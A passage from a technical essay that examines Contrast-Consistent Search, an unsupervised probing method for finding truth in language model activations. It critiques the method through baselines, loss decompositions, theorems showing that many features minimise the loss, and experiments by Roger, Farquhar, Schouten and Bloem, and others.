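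Burns wrote in the companion post that it had been unclear whether unlabeled activations could be used to classify statements better than chance. On these datasets, a random direction did so when the test answers were used to choose which side of it counted as true.

The orientation rule cannot explain most of this result. Before orientation, random probes average 50 per cent, because each set of weights is as likely as its opposite, which reverses every guess. Choosing the better labeling would add about two points if a probe's guesses were independent, but here it added about 25. A random probe's guesses must therefore be strongly related to one another.

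The prediction formula shows why. CCS answers "yes" when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). The bias b is the same in both, so this happens exactly when

θᵀ[φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)] > 0

Each question becomes one point, the difference between its two normalised activations, and the probe divides these points with a flat boundary through the origin. If the questions with the answer "yes" cluster on one side of the origin and those with the answer "no" cluster on the opposite side, even a randomly placed boundary through the origin often separates most of one cluster from most of the other.

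A simplified model shows how strong the clustering must be. Suppose the two clusters are centred at m and −m, and that the points scatter around these centres equally in every direction. Let r be the length of m divided by the typical distance of a point from the centre of its cluster. When the activations have many dimensions, the average accuracy of a random probe after orientation is

½ + arctan(r)/π

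This is 50 per cent when r is zero and 75 per cent when r is one. In this model, an average of 75 per cent means that the separation between "yes" and "no" questions accounts for half the variation among the points. Real activations do not scatter equally in every direction, so this is only a rough guide. But it suggests that on the easy datasets, contrast pairs and normalisation had made the correct answer a very large feature of the data before any training.

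The 75 per cent is not comparable with the 71.2 per cent that CCS averaged over all ten datasets, because Roger tested only datasets that a supervised probe could solve. Replying to Roger's post, Burns doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets, and recalled that they had performed close to chance in an earlier check in one narrow setting. Burns suggested that truth should be especially prominent in UnifiedQA's activations because the model was trained to answer questions.

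Burns also disputed Roger's summary, which said that CCS beat random probes but "not by a huge margin". He pointed out that where random probes reach 75 per cent accuracy and CCS reaches 95, the error rate falls from 25 to 5 per cent, a fivefold reduction. This is a fair point, and Roger also found that CCS did better than lucky random probes would. But compared with a coin toss, the same result would look like a tenfold reduction, from 50 to 5 per cent. Burns agreed that comparing with 50 per cent was misleading and that future work should use random probes as a baseline.

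Comparing a method with one random probe is not enough, because some random probes perform much better than others by chance. Farquhar and colleagues, who used the random probe as their minimum baseline, ran each method from 50 random starts and reported all the results. Burns and colleagues kept only the run with the lowest loss, which is legitimate as part of the method but hides how often training produces a poor probe.

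Prompting has an equivalent of the random probe. Canavan and colleagues showed the model several example questions with randomly assigned answers before the real question. These examples show the task's format but carry no information about which answers are correct. If a method that generates examples without labels does no better than this baseline, the answers it generates don't explain any improvement. The ceiling uses the same kind of prompt with the correct answers.

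### Early-exit readouts

A probe may also beat the model's answers simply because it reads an earlier layer. To separate these two explanations, researchers can read the model's answer at that layer without training a probe, which is called an early-exit readout. A language model normally turns the activations of its last layer into a score for every possible next token by rescaling them and multiplying them by a fixed matrix. The simplest early-exit method, the logit lens, applies the same two steps to an earlier layer:

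scores at layer ℓ = W · LayerNorm(h_ℓ)

h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ, LayerNorm is the rescaling step, and W is the model's output matrix. The researcher then compares the scores for "yes" and "no". The method needs no labels, contrast pairs or training.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, showed how much the layer can matter. They gave language models worked examples followed by a question, and in one condition they systematically swapped the labels in the examples. Accuracy in the early layers was similar whether the examples were correct or incorrect. The two conditions diverged at a certain depth, between layers 13 and 14 for GPT-J on nearly all datasets, after which accuracy with incorrect examples fell.

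With the swapped labels, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy averaged 37.4 per cent over 14 tasks, and it rose to 47.7 per cent when Halawi and colleagues disabled the layers after the sixteenth. Some tasks had more than two possible answers, so chance was below 50 per cent. With correct examples, disabling these layers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gain with swapped labels was much smaller for two other models, at 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX.

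The experiments on GPT-J show that a model's ordinary answer mechanism can resist false examples if researchers read it at an early enough layer. This weakens the argument for CCS based on UnifiedQA, where the probe resisted the absurd prefix on the encoder's activations but not on the decoder's. A probe that holds up against a misleading prompt may do so because of the layer it reads rather than how it was trained.

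In their 2023 paper, Bashkansky and colleagues added early-exit baselines to the original CCS experiments to find where CCS adds value. The comparison is most natural for models such as GPT-J, which generate text one token at a time. In T5 and UnifiedQA, CCS used the encoder, whose activations do not lead directly to word scores. So for T5, the model with by far the largest gain, it is hard to use the logit lens to separate the benefit of CCS from that of reading a different part of the network.

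The choice of layer can also bias a comparison between probes. Canavan and colleagues used the same layer for all their probes, the one where CCS performed best on an unmodified set of mathematics problems. Sharing a layer makes the probes easy to compare, but this choice may favor CCS over a method that works better at another layer.

### Which comparison to run first

The order matters because some results make the later comparisons pointless.

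1. **Settle the scoring rule.** The researcher decides how to orient the probe, preferably with a few labeled questions outside the test set, and simulates random guesses under the same rule. On 400 balanced questions, a score of 52 per cent with orientation chosen afterwards is no evidence of anything.
2. **Train a supervised probe and test it on new questions.** If it stays near chance, a linear probe probably can't read the answer from this layer and token, and the sensible next step is to try others. If it does well, a poor result from the unsupervised probe is the fault of the method.
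3. **Score many random probes.** If the trained probe falls within their usual range, its training has added nothing detectable. If random probes already do well, the dataset is too easy to show much about the method, and harder questions are needed.
4. **Ask the model directly, with and without calibration.** A probe that beats only the raw answers may have done no more than remove a preference for "yes" or "no". One that loses to the calibrated answers is no use for answering these questions, although it could still be useful where the model's outputs are untruthful. Showing that requires a test in which the outputs are actually wrong.
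5. **Read the model's answers at earlier layers.** The researcher should choose the layer without looking at the test answers. If an early-exit readout matches the probe, the advantage comes from the depth. If the probe is still ahead, it has found information that the model's own output matrix does not extract at any of the layers tested.

A probe that passes all five has learned something useful from unlabeled activations. But its success may not depend on its particular loss, since principal component analysis (PCA) or k-means clustering on the same contrast pairs might do just as well.

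## Finding which part of the method does the work

CCS combines contrast pairs, normalisation and a two-term loss, and only the loss refers to the logic of truth. If another training method does equally well on the same contrast pairs, the accuracy of CCS is poor evidence that this logic helped.

### Replacing the loss and keeping the pairs

Burns and colleagues made this comparison themselves. For each question, they subtracted one normalised activation from the other and looked for a direction that splits these differences into two groups. Their simplest method was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the differences vary most. The answer to a question is then "yes" or "no" depending on which side of zero its difference falls along that direction.

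Variance depends on scale, however. A network could store a feature at ten times its size and shrink it again in the next layer, which would change the variance a hundredfold without changing the network's behavior. Burns and colleagues therefore also tried a "bimodal salience search", which looks for two tight, well-separated groups by minimising

(variance of the values below 0 + variance of the values above 0) / variance of all the values

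Neither method contains a rule that probabilities should sum to one. Their accuracies differ between an earlier and a later version of the paper, while CCS's accuracies are the same in both versions.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS, both versions | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| PCA, earlier | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 58.9 | 69.2 |
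| PCA, later | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal search, earlier | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 76.7 | 69.8 |
| Bimodal search, later | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |

A difference in the scaling step may explain the change. The earlier version describes dividing each dimension by its own standard deviation, while the later one describes dividing all dimensions by a single number. This choice affects which direction has the most variance.

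Burns and colleagues took these results as a sign that truth is a prominent feature of the activations. In May 2023 the researcher Scott Emmons used the same comparison to argue that the contrast pairs produced nearly all of the method's performance and that the new loss added little. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Emmons pointed out that the simpler methods were 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. Those percentages match the numbers in the earlier version. With the later numbers, both simpler methods are between 98 and 99 per cent as effective.

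These percentages make the methods look closer than they are, because a coin toss would be 70 per cent as accurate as CCS. Counting only accuracy above 50 per cent, PCA achieves 91 per cent of what CCS does in the earlier version and 95 per cent in the later one. CCS beats the models' own calibrated answers by four points, and PCA achieves half of that gain by the earlier numbers and nearly three quarters by the later ones. Emmons's conclusion still holds, but CCS's loss function accounts for a larger share of the headline result than "97 per cent" suggests.

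The remaining gap also varies by model. In the later version, CCS beats PCA by about three points on T5 and UnifiedQA but loses to it by 3.6 points on RoBERTa. Its largest advantage, 12.3 points, is on T0, which Burns and colleagues left out of the average. That advantage seems to reflect a weakness of PCA rather than a need for the consistency loss, because the bimodal search scores 1.4 points higher than CCS on T0 without using that loss.

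Methods that replace the CCS loss also keep its other advantages. PCA and the bimodal search are almost as insensitive to prompt wording as CCS, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 3.7 points against 3.2. The absurd prefix lowered UnifiedQA's own accuracy by 9.5 points, but PCA lost only 2.1 points and the bimodal search gained 3.4, twice as much as CCS gained.

### The same comparison on a larger model

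Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added k-means, which divides the differences into two clusters by assigning each one to the nearer cluster centre. With ordinary prompts, k-means and PCA did as well as CCS or better overall across the layers tested. Their accuracy also varied less between random starts.

Part of this difference arises because the comparison includes every CCS run instead of only the one with the lowest loss. But PCA has little need to select among runs, because an algorithm can compute its best solution directly.

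Similar accuracy does not prove that two methods give the same answers. Two classifiers that are each right 80 per cent of the time could make their mistakes on different questions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore measured how often CCS and PCA agreed, and compared this with the agreement expected from independent methods. If the methods have accuracies a and b, they should agree by chance on a fraction

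ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

of the questions. For two methods with 80 per cent accuracy, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68 per cent. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this formula predicts in every case tested.

That is some evidence that the two methods find similar features, but even two quite different methods will tend to fail on the same hard questions, and so agree more often than if their errors were independent. A stricter test would check whether CCS and PCA agree with each other more than either agrees with a supervised probe of similar accuracy, or compare the directions themselves.

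### What the pairs contribute

A simple calculation shows why contrast pairs could be so powerful. Suppose each activation is the sum of two independent parts. One part is the same for both texts in a pair and reflects things like topic, length and style. The other depends on whether the text is true. If the shared part accounts for 99 per cent of the variance, PCA on the individual texts will pick out topic or style and almost entirely miss truth. Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels the shared part, so the part that depends on truth accounts for all of the variance in the differences.

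Real pairs are less clean, because normalisation removes only the average effect of the answer word. Still, the subtraction removes most of what is unrelated to the answer before any search begins. Burns and colleagues note that their PCA method resembles a 2016 method by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who looked for a gender direction in the differences between paired words such as "she" and "he". Burns and colleagues also found that, although results varied greatly between datasets, CCS could sometimes do well after training on a single contrast pair, so in those cases the direction was probably not hard to find.

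Replacing the loss tests only one part of Emmons's claim. It shows that the loss is largely replaceable, but not that the pairs are indispensable. No experiment can keep the loss and remove the pairs, because the loss compares the two halves of a pair. There is some evidence that the pairs matter from a related project by Nora Belrose and colleagues at EleutherAI, a research group that develops open language models. They reported in 2024 that their probes often needed to score both texts and take the difference to perform well.

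### PCA on pairs already rewards consistency

It may seem a strange coincidence that a method with no notion of truth does nearly as well as one built around it. Belrose and colleagues showed that the two have more in common than it appears. Choose any direction, and let X be the score of the "Yes" text along it and Y the score of the "No" text. PCA chooses the direction that maximises the variance of X − Y. By the usual formula for the variance of a difference,

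Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Writing E for the average over all questions, we can replace each variance by E[X²] − E[X]² and the covariance by E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. Collecting the terms gives

Var(X − Y) = (E[X²] + E[Y²]) − 2E[XY] − (E[X] − E[Y])²

The expression E[X²] + E[Y²] is large when scores are far from zero, so it acts as a confidence term. The consistency term, −2E[XY], is large when the two texts of a pair get scores with opposite signs. The last term measures the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, and it disappears because normalisation sets both averages to zero.

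The table applies the formula to four hypothetical directions, all with an average score of zero.

| Direction | Scores for a pair | Confidence | Consistency | Var(X − Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and −1, or −1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Topic | 1 and 1, or −1 and −1 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| A faint but consistent feature | 0.1 and −0.1, or the reverse | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| A strong quirk unrelated between the texts | 2 or −2 for each text, at random | 8 | 0 | 8 |

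PCA ignores topic and the faint feature, much as CCS is meant to. But it would rank the strong quirk above truth, because in PCA a high confidence term can make up for low consistency. CCS would penalise the quirk, which gives both texts of a pair the same sign half the time. CCS probabilities can't go above 1, so very large scores can't make up for these contradictions.

Given this decomposition, Emmons's comparison could mean that searching for consistency is unnecessary, since a standard method does about as well. It could also mean that PCA on contrast pairs already searches for consistency, so the comparison didn't test what happens without that search. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely, but the formula shows that this is too strong. They also argued that if two methods with such different motivations behave alike, future methods may too.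 That argument is somewhat weaker if the two methods are more similar than their motivations suggest.

### Testing the terms separately

To choose between these readings, researchers have to vary the terms of the loss rather than swap whole methods. Schouten and Bloem found that the consistency loss works badly alone, and they also tested the confidence loss alone. On the same five datasets, confidence-only probes averaged about 94 per cent accuracy, against 96 per cent for full CCS. Adding the consistency loss mainly made the results more reliable. On film reviews, for example, confidence-only probes averaged 81 per cent with a standard deviation of 9 points, while full CCS reached 87 per cent from almost every starting point.

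They also compared the directions the probes found. On the film reviews, probes trained only on consistency had almost no component along the directions in which the activations varied most, while probes trained only on confidence had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the single most variable direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) This supports the first reading, since much of CCS's accuracy seems to come from favoring high-variance directions, as PCA does.

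The project at EleutherAI reached a similar result on a harder test. Belrose and colleagues gave each term in the decomposition its own weight and added two more terms. One rewarded giving the same score to paraphrases of a statement, and the other used labels to separate true statements from false ones. The quirky models they used make systematic errors when "Bob" appears in the prompt. They trained the probes on easy questions with "Alice" in the prompt, which the models answer truthfully, and tested them on harder questions with "Bob".

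The variance term helped, which surprised the team because they had suspected that a term with no principled justification would be useless. The consistency term made the probes worse when results were averaged over all layers. The best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.611 for an equal mix of variance and consistency and 0.63 for a simple probe based only on labels. Chance is 0.5, so none of these probes was good, and the team described all the effects as small. They called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful.

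### Where consistency makes a difference

Schouten and Bloem tested the separate losses on activations at the answer word, where truth is often already the feature that varies most in the differences. They also compared complete methods one token later, at the full stop after the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the median of 30 random starts for CCS. The last column shows their new method, difference-relative contrast.

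| Dataset | CCS, answer word | PCA, answer word | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | New method, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| City locations | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 | 82 | 93 | 86 | 89 |
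| SNLI | 86 | 77 | 85 | 81 | 87 |

At the full stop, PCA is close to chance on three datasets where CCS exceeds 90 per cent. The information is still present in the differences, but not in the most variable direction. The second most variable direction is 97 per cent accurate for cities and 92 per cent for Amazon reviews, and the fourth is 94 per cent accurate for comparisons. The first direction looks like the strong quirk in the earlier table, with a lot of variance and little to do with the answer. The gap between CCS and PCA on these datasets is the best evidence that CCS does something PCA does not.

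The particular CCS loss may not be necessary. Fry and colleagues had already replaced it in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* with a loss that, as Schouten and Bloem describe it, uses the sum and the difference of each pair's activations. Fry and colleagues argued that CCS effectively trades off the probe's angles to these two vectors. Farquhar and colleagues report that the modified method was more accurate even though its outputs clustered around 0.5. A direction can therefore separate true from false without producing confident outputs, which casts doubt on treating a CCS probe's outputs as the model's probabilities.

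Schouten and Bloem's method goes further and removes the training altogether. They reasoned that along a good direction the two scores in a pair should cancel when added, so the sum X + Y should vary much less than the scores themselves. For normalised activations, the difference is

E[(X + Y)²] − (E[X²] + E[Y²]) = 2E[XY]

The method finds the direction that makes this quantity as negative as possible. This is an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that gives a set of perpendicular directions and a number, the eigenvalue, for each. It has an exact solution, so the method doesn't need a random starting point and can't fail because of a bad one.

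2E[XY] is PCA's consistency term with the sign reversed, so the new method is PCA without the confidence term. It matches CCS on the three datasets where PCA fails. In the table of hypothetical directions, truth scores 2 on the consistency term and the strong quirk scores 0.

This is compatible with the finding that the consistency loss alone works badly, because that loss is small for any direction along which both scores are near zero, even if the direction means little. The term −2E[XY] rewards scores that are both opposite and large, so it is near zero for such a direction, as the faint feature shows. Schouten and Bloem call the property they want relative contrast consistency, meaning that the scores cancel closely compared with how much they vary.

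So the second reading is right on some data. Rewarding opposite scores can matter a great deal when truth is not the most variable feature, although this doesn't require the sigmoid or two-part loss of CCS. EleutherAI's results are a reason for caution, because a very similar term slightly reduced accuracy when probes had to transfer to untruthful contexts. Schouten and Bloem used one layer of one model and did not test that kind of transfer.

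### Contrast pairs as a tool

Farquhar and colleagues rejected the claim that CCS discovers knowledge, but they thought contrast pairs might still be useful for interpretability. Researchers can write pairs of texts that differ in any property they want to study, not only truth, and examine what changes in the activations.

Schouten and Bloem did this for truth and negation together. They wrote four versions of each statement about a city, naming either the right or the wrong country, with or without a "not". Their method found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2-7b. One separated true statements from false ones, another showed whether a statement would be true without the "not", and the third showed whether it contained one.

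The eigenvalues can also show when a set of pairs has failed to isolate one property. If the pairs have isolated one, one eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest, as it was for Amazon reviews. On COPA, a dataset of questions about causes and effects, two stood out. The pairs with the most extreme scores showed that the top direction tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, such as dinner guests being gracious or going hungry. The second direction picked the right answer 70 per cent of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS probes, but the correct answers were needed to identify it as the one to use.

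## Checking whether the objective singles out knowledge

On COPA, the direction that best satisfied contrast consistency tracked whether an answer was pleasant. Researchers can foresee this kind of failure before running any model by listing what else would satisfy the objective. Burns and colleagues expected the list to be short for CCS. A researcher can check this on paper by choosing a property unrelated to truth, writing down what a probe for it would output, and putting those outputs into the loss. If the loss is as low as it would be for truth, a low loss gives no reason to think that the probe has found truth.

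### A zero loss for any yes-no property

Farquhar and colleagues made this substitution for every yes-no property at once. Let h be any rule that gives each question q a 1 or a 0. It could be 1 when the question begins with "Is" and 0 otherwise. Now define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h(q)  and  p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Substituting these outputs into the two parts of the CCS loss gives

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

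confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because either h or 1 − h must be 0. The averaged prediction is ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h, so the probe answers "yes" exactly when h is 1. This is their Theorem 1, which the table applies to four questions.

| Question | Correct answer | h (begins with "Is") | p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
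| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is seven a prime number? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Do spiders have six legs? | No | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the four right, no better than chance, but its loss is as low as a perfect truth probe's. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to assign ones and zeros to four questions, and all 16 have zero loss. Only two are useful, the correct answers and their exact reverse.

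The loss does exclude some probes, such as one that outputs h for both texts of a pair. That probe would give 1 and 1, or 0 and 0, so its consistency loss would always be 1. The probe must instead detect whether the answer word in each text matches h. If h is 1 for the question "Is Paris in Spain?", then "Is Paris in Spain? Yes" is a match and "Is Paris in Spain? No" is not. This kind of combination of two yes-no properties is called an exclusive or, or XOR. Truth has the same form, because a text in a contrast pair is true when its answer word matches the correct answer. The CCS loss therefore requires the probe to compare the answer word with some property of the question, but doesn't specify which property.

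### The same loss for imperfect probes

A real probe never reaches zero loss, because a sigmoid's outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1. One might still hope that among real probes, those for truth would have the lowest loss. Theorem 2 removes this hope, at least on paper. Take any probe p and any set of answers g that you would like it to give. Wherever p already gives the answer in g, leave its two outputs alone. Wherever it doesn't, replace each output by one minus itself. If f(q) is p's original answer, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", the new probe is

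p′(x) = p(x) ⊕ [f(q) ⊕ g(q)],  where a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a

The symbol ⊕ extends XOR to numbers between 0 and 1. The bracket is 0 where the answers agree, which leaves p unchanged, and 1 where they differ, which turns p into 1 − p.

Flipping a pair of outputs reverses the sign inside the consistency loss:

(1 − p(x⁺)) − p(x⁻) = −[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]

The square therefore stays the same. The original confidence loss can change, because it measures only how close the smaller output is to 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for their corrected version, whose minimum also includes 1 − p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). Flipping only reorders these four numbers, so the minimum stays the same. But the averaged prediction changes from p̃ to 1 − p̃, which reverses the answer unless p̃ was exactly 0.5.

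So if a truth probe has a loss of 0.03, another probe can have the same loss and give any answers you choose. As Varma told Filan, you could in theory flip the prediction on any data point and keep exactly the same loss.

### What a linear probe can learn

The theorems are about the loss, but CCS also includes a linear probe and a training procedure. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express these other solutions, and that training may not find them. Reversing the sign of a linear probe's weights and bias flips all its answers, but flipping only the answers to questions that begin with "Is" requires a suitable direction in the activations.

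The objective may only weakly restrict which probes fit the training questions. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions for most datasets. With one prompt wording, that gives 1,200 activations, two per question, and each GPT-J activation has 4,096 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than points, a linear probe can almost always fit any labeling that uses both answers, and increasing its weights then brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. They used about nine wordings per dataset, which makes such a fit harder. A probe that has memorized its training questions is also useless on new ones. The more serious alternatives to truth are other features that the model itself represents, because a probe for one of those would also work on new questions.

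Those features have to be XORs with the answer word, and a linear probe can't build an XOR out of two separate directions. With h on a horizontal axis and the answer word on a vertical one, the four combinations form the corners of a square. The two matches are at opposite corners, so no straight line separates them from the other two. The model would need another direction for the XOR itself.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of Farquhar, had suggested that models would have such directions for unrelated features. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, thought this absurd and set out to refute it. The experiments in Marks (2024), *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, used statements about the locations of cities, half of which contained "not". Marks put "Alice:" before some and "Bob:" before the others. A linear probe on the activations of Llama-2-13B could detect almost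 perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, and every other pair of features Marks tried gave a similar result.

The probe still worked after Marks centred the statements with and without "not" separately, much as CCS centres the "Yes" and "No" texts. Normalisation can therefore remove the answer word but leave its XOR with another feature intact, as Marks conceded to Shah. The effect may not be universal, since a reader who tried a different model and dataset got over 90 per cent accuracy for the individual features but at most 75 per cent for their XOR.

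The activations did not vary much along these XOR directions. "Not" showed up in the most variable direction of the data and the speaker's name in the third, but their XOR showed up only from the sixth onwards. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence loss pulls CCS towards high-variance directions. So although a linear probe can often express an unintended feature, CCS is likely to learn it only if the activations vary a lot along it. When Farquhar and colleagues added random words to the prompts, CCS sometimes learned to detect those words instead of the right answer.

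Which feature CCS finds therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning everything besides the loss that favours one solution over another, such as the prompt, the model and the optimiser. Filan defended CCS on these grounds, arguing that there is little to represent about a simple statement besides its content, which could make its truth prominent. Varma agreed that this might hold in many simple cases. But a politically charged statement also suggests a certain kind of speaker, and the model may represent what that speaker believes more strongly than what is true, even though either would satisfy the loss.

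Filan also asked whether adding more rules of logic would help, such as the rule that anyone who believes both A and "A implies B" should believe B. A rule like this would exclude "begins with 'Is'", which doesn't follow implications, but not the beliefs of a coherent person or fictional character. Filan and Varma discussed an extreme case, in which an intelligent agent considers a claim by imagining a world where its own belief about the claim is wrong. The agent then represents two coherent sets of beliefs with opposite answers, and no consistency rule would single out its own. Varma thought it more promising to look at how a model computes its beliefs. The model may compute what is true before it computes what someone else thinks, in which case the earlier feature would be the one to read.

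### The same problem in image models

Farquhar and colleagues compare their result with an earlier one about images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to describe unlabeled images with a separate number for each underlying factor, such as an object's shape or position. They proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data without built-in assumptions, because infinitely many descriptions that mix the factors together fit the images equally well.

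Suppose two factors z₁ and z₂ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and have the same distribution, although each mixes both factors. No one can tell from the images which pair is the original.

Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels. They left open the possibility that the goal could be reached, since real data may have structure that a method can exploit, but they asked researchers to state the assumptions they rely on.

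For CCS, the assumption would be roughly that truth is the most prominent feature that differs between the two texts in a pair. This sounds much less principled than a claim about the laws of probability, but experiments can check it on each dataset.

### Loss on new questions

If a probe can reach a low loss by memorising its training questions, its loss on new ones is more informative. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger compared this test loss with that of a probe that ignores its input and outputs the same number p for every text. The original CCS loss for such a probe is

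[p − (1 − p)]² + p² = (2p − 1)² + p² = 5p² − 4p + 1

The slope, 10p − 4, is zero at p = 0.4, where the loss is 0.8 − 1.6 + 1 = 0.2. A trained probe should do better, but Roger found that CCS probes sometimes had a test loss above 0.2.

The same probes could still be accurate. Suppose a probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.95 and the wrong answer 0.90. It rates both as true, so its consistency loss is 0.72, its confidence loss is 0.81 and the total is about 1.53. The prediction is still right, because the correct answer has the higher probability. If 15 per cent of pairs looked like this and the rest had no loss, the average loss would be 0.23 and every answer could be correct.

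On new questions, Roger found many pairs in which accurate probes rated both texts as true or both as false, so the probes often lacked the consistency that was supposed to make them truth-like. Roger interpreted this as severe overfitting and recommended more training data or stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights. The original paper had illustrated CCS with a histogram of confident, well-separated predictions, but Burns and colleagues had forgotten to mention that these were for training questions.

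Burns replied that the difference between training and test questions matters little for an unsupervised method. Someone who wants answers to superhuman questions can include them in the training data, since CCS doesn't need labels. This is a legitimate way to use the method, but it leaves the user without a good check, because the only loss available for those questions is a training loss, and a flexible enough probe can make that low with any set of answers.

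### Twenty perpendicular probes

Roger used a procedure that Nora Belrose had suggested, which he called recursive CCS, to find out how many different directions satisfy CCS. It trains one CCS probe, then another whose direction must be perpendicular to the first, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, accuracy went from 92 per cent for the first probe to 91 per cent for the second, and declined only slightly across 20 probes.

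Roger took this as evidence against Burns's hope that a few bits of information would be enough to identify the model's beliefs. Combinations of the 20 probes often worked well too. If each probe can be in or out of a combination, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) candidates, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

Burns agreed that CCS had not found a uniquely good direction, but asked how many of the directions sort statements differently. When two clusters lie far apart in a space with many dimensions, boundaries at many different angles can separate them. In the same discussion, Roger gave a simple example in which all the true statements are at (1, 1, …, 1) and all the false ones are at (−1, −1, …, −1). The coordinate axes are perpendicular, but each one alone classifies every statement correctly, so they all give the same answers.

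Probes trained with labels can also separate the same classes along different directions. *Null It Out* (2020) removes a protected attribute from a model's representations by training a classifier for the attribute, removing the direction it uses, and repeating, because a new classifier can often still recover the attribute after one removal. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, compared three ways of fitting a labeled probe to the same activations. All three separated the classes cleanly, though the average cosine similarities between their directions were only 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30.

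However, probes with different directions sometimes behave differently. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that most pairs of truth probes trained on different tasks had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and that probes worked on each other's tasks only when their directions were more closely aligned. Roger's probes, by contrast, were all trained on the same combined data. Their directions alone are not enough to tell whether they detect one feature or several.

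Accuracy can't show that two probes detect the same feature. If one probe is wrong on 8 per cent of questions and another on 9 per cent, they can disagree on at most 17 per cent, so any two accurate probes will give similar answers on the test questions, even if they detect different features.

### Removing the difference in means

Another of Roger's experiments seemed to favor Burns. Roger used labels to calculate the mean activation of the true statements and that of the false ones, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction δ. The next step was to remove each activation's component along δ:

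x′ = x − (δᵀx / δᵀδ) δ

After the removal, CCS and supervised probes both fell to about 50 per cent accuracy, whereas removing the direction found by CCS had lowered accuracy by only one point. Roger concluded that a single direction contains all the linearly available information about truth and that CCS does not find it. Burns thought the result suggested that there was functionally just one truth-like feature. He proposed looking for its direction without labels, by using CCS to sort the statements into two groups and taking the difference between the groups' means.

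The drop to 50 per cent follows mostly from linear algebra. The means of the two classes differ by δ, so removing δ makes them equal. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when the class means are equal, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for a broad family of losses that includes the one used in logistic regression. The proof uses the fact that replacing every activation with the mean of its class cannot raise a linear predictor's average loss. If the means are equal, the predictor then gives every statement the same output, which is a constant guess.

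As Marks and Tegmark explain in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), it also follows that δ is the only single direction whose removal has this effect. Removing any other direction leaves some information behind, however well that direction classifies. Logistic regression fails this test too, so the failure is not specific to CCS.

A reader raised this objection below Roger's post and reproduced the effect with artificial data. Roger agreed that the effect was not specific to neural networks, but replied that equal means don't guarantee 50 per cent accuracy. Suppose that of ten true statements, nine score 1 and one scores −9, while of ten false statements, nine score −1 and one scores 9. Both means are zero, but a threshold at zero classifies 90 per cent of the statements correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which proposed removing the difference in means,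 describes this sensitivity to outliers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear classifiers may also recover what a linear one cannot.

The experiment doesn't support Burns's inference either. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions, and each takes the value 1 or −1 and matches the truth on 90 per cent of statements, with independent errors. They disagree on 18 per cent of statements, so they are functionally different. The difference in means between true and false statements points equally along both directions. Removing it leaves only the difference between the two features, which has the same distribution for true and false statements. A single removal therefore destroys all the information about truth, even though two features carried it.

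### An experiment that would decide the matter

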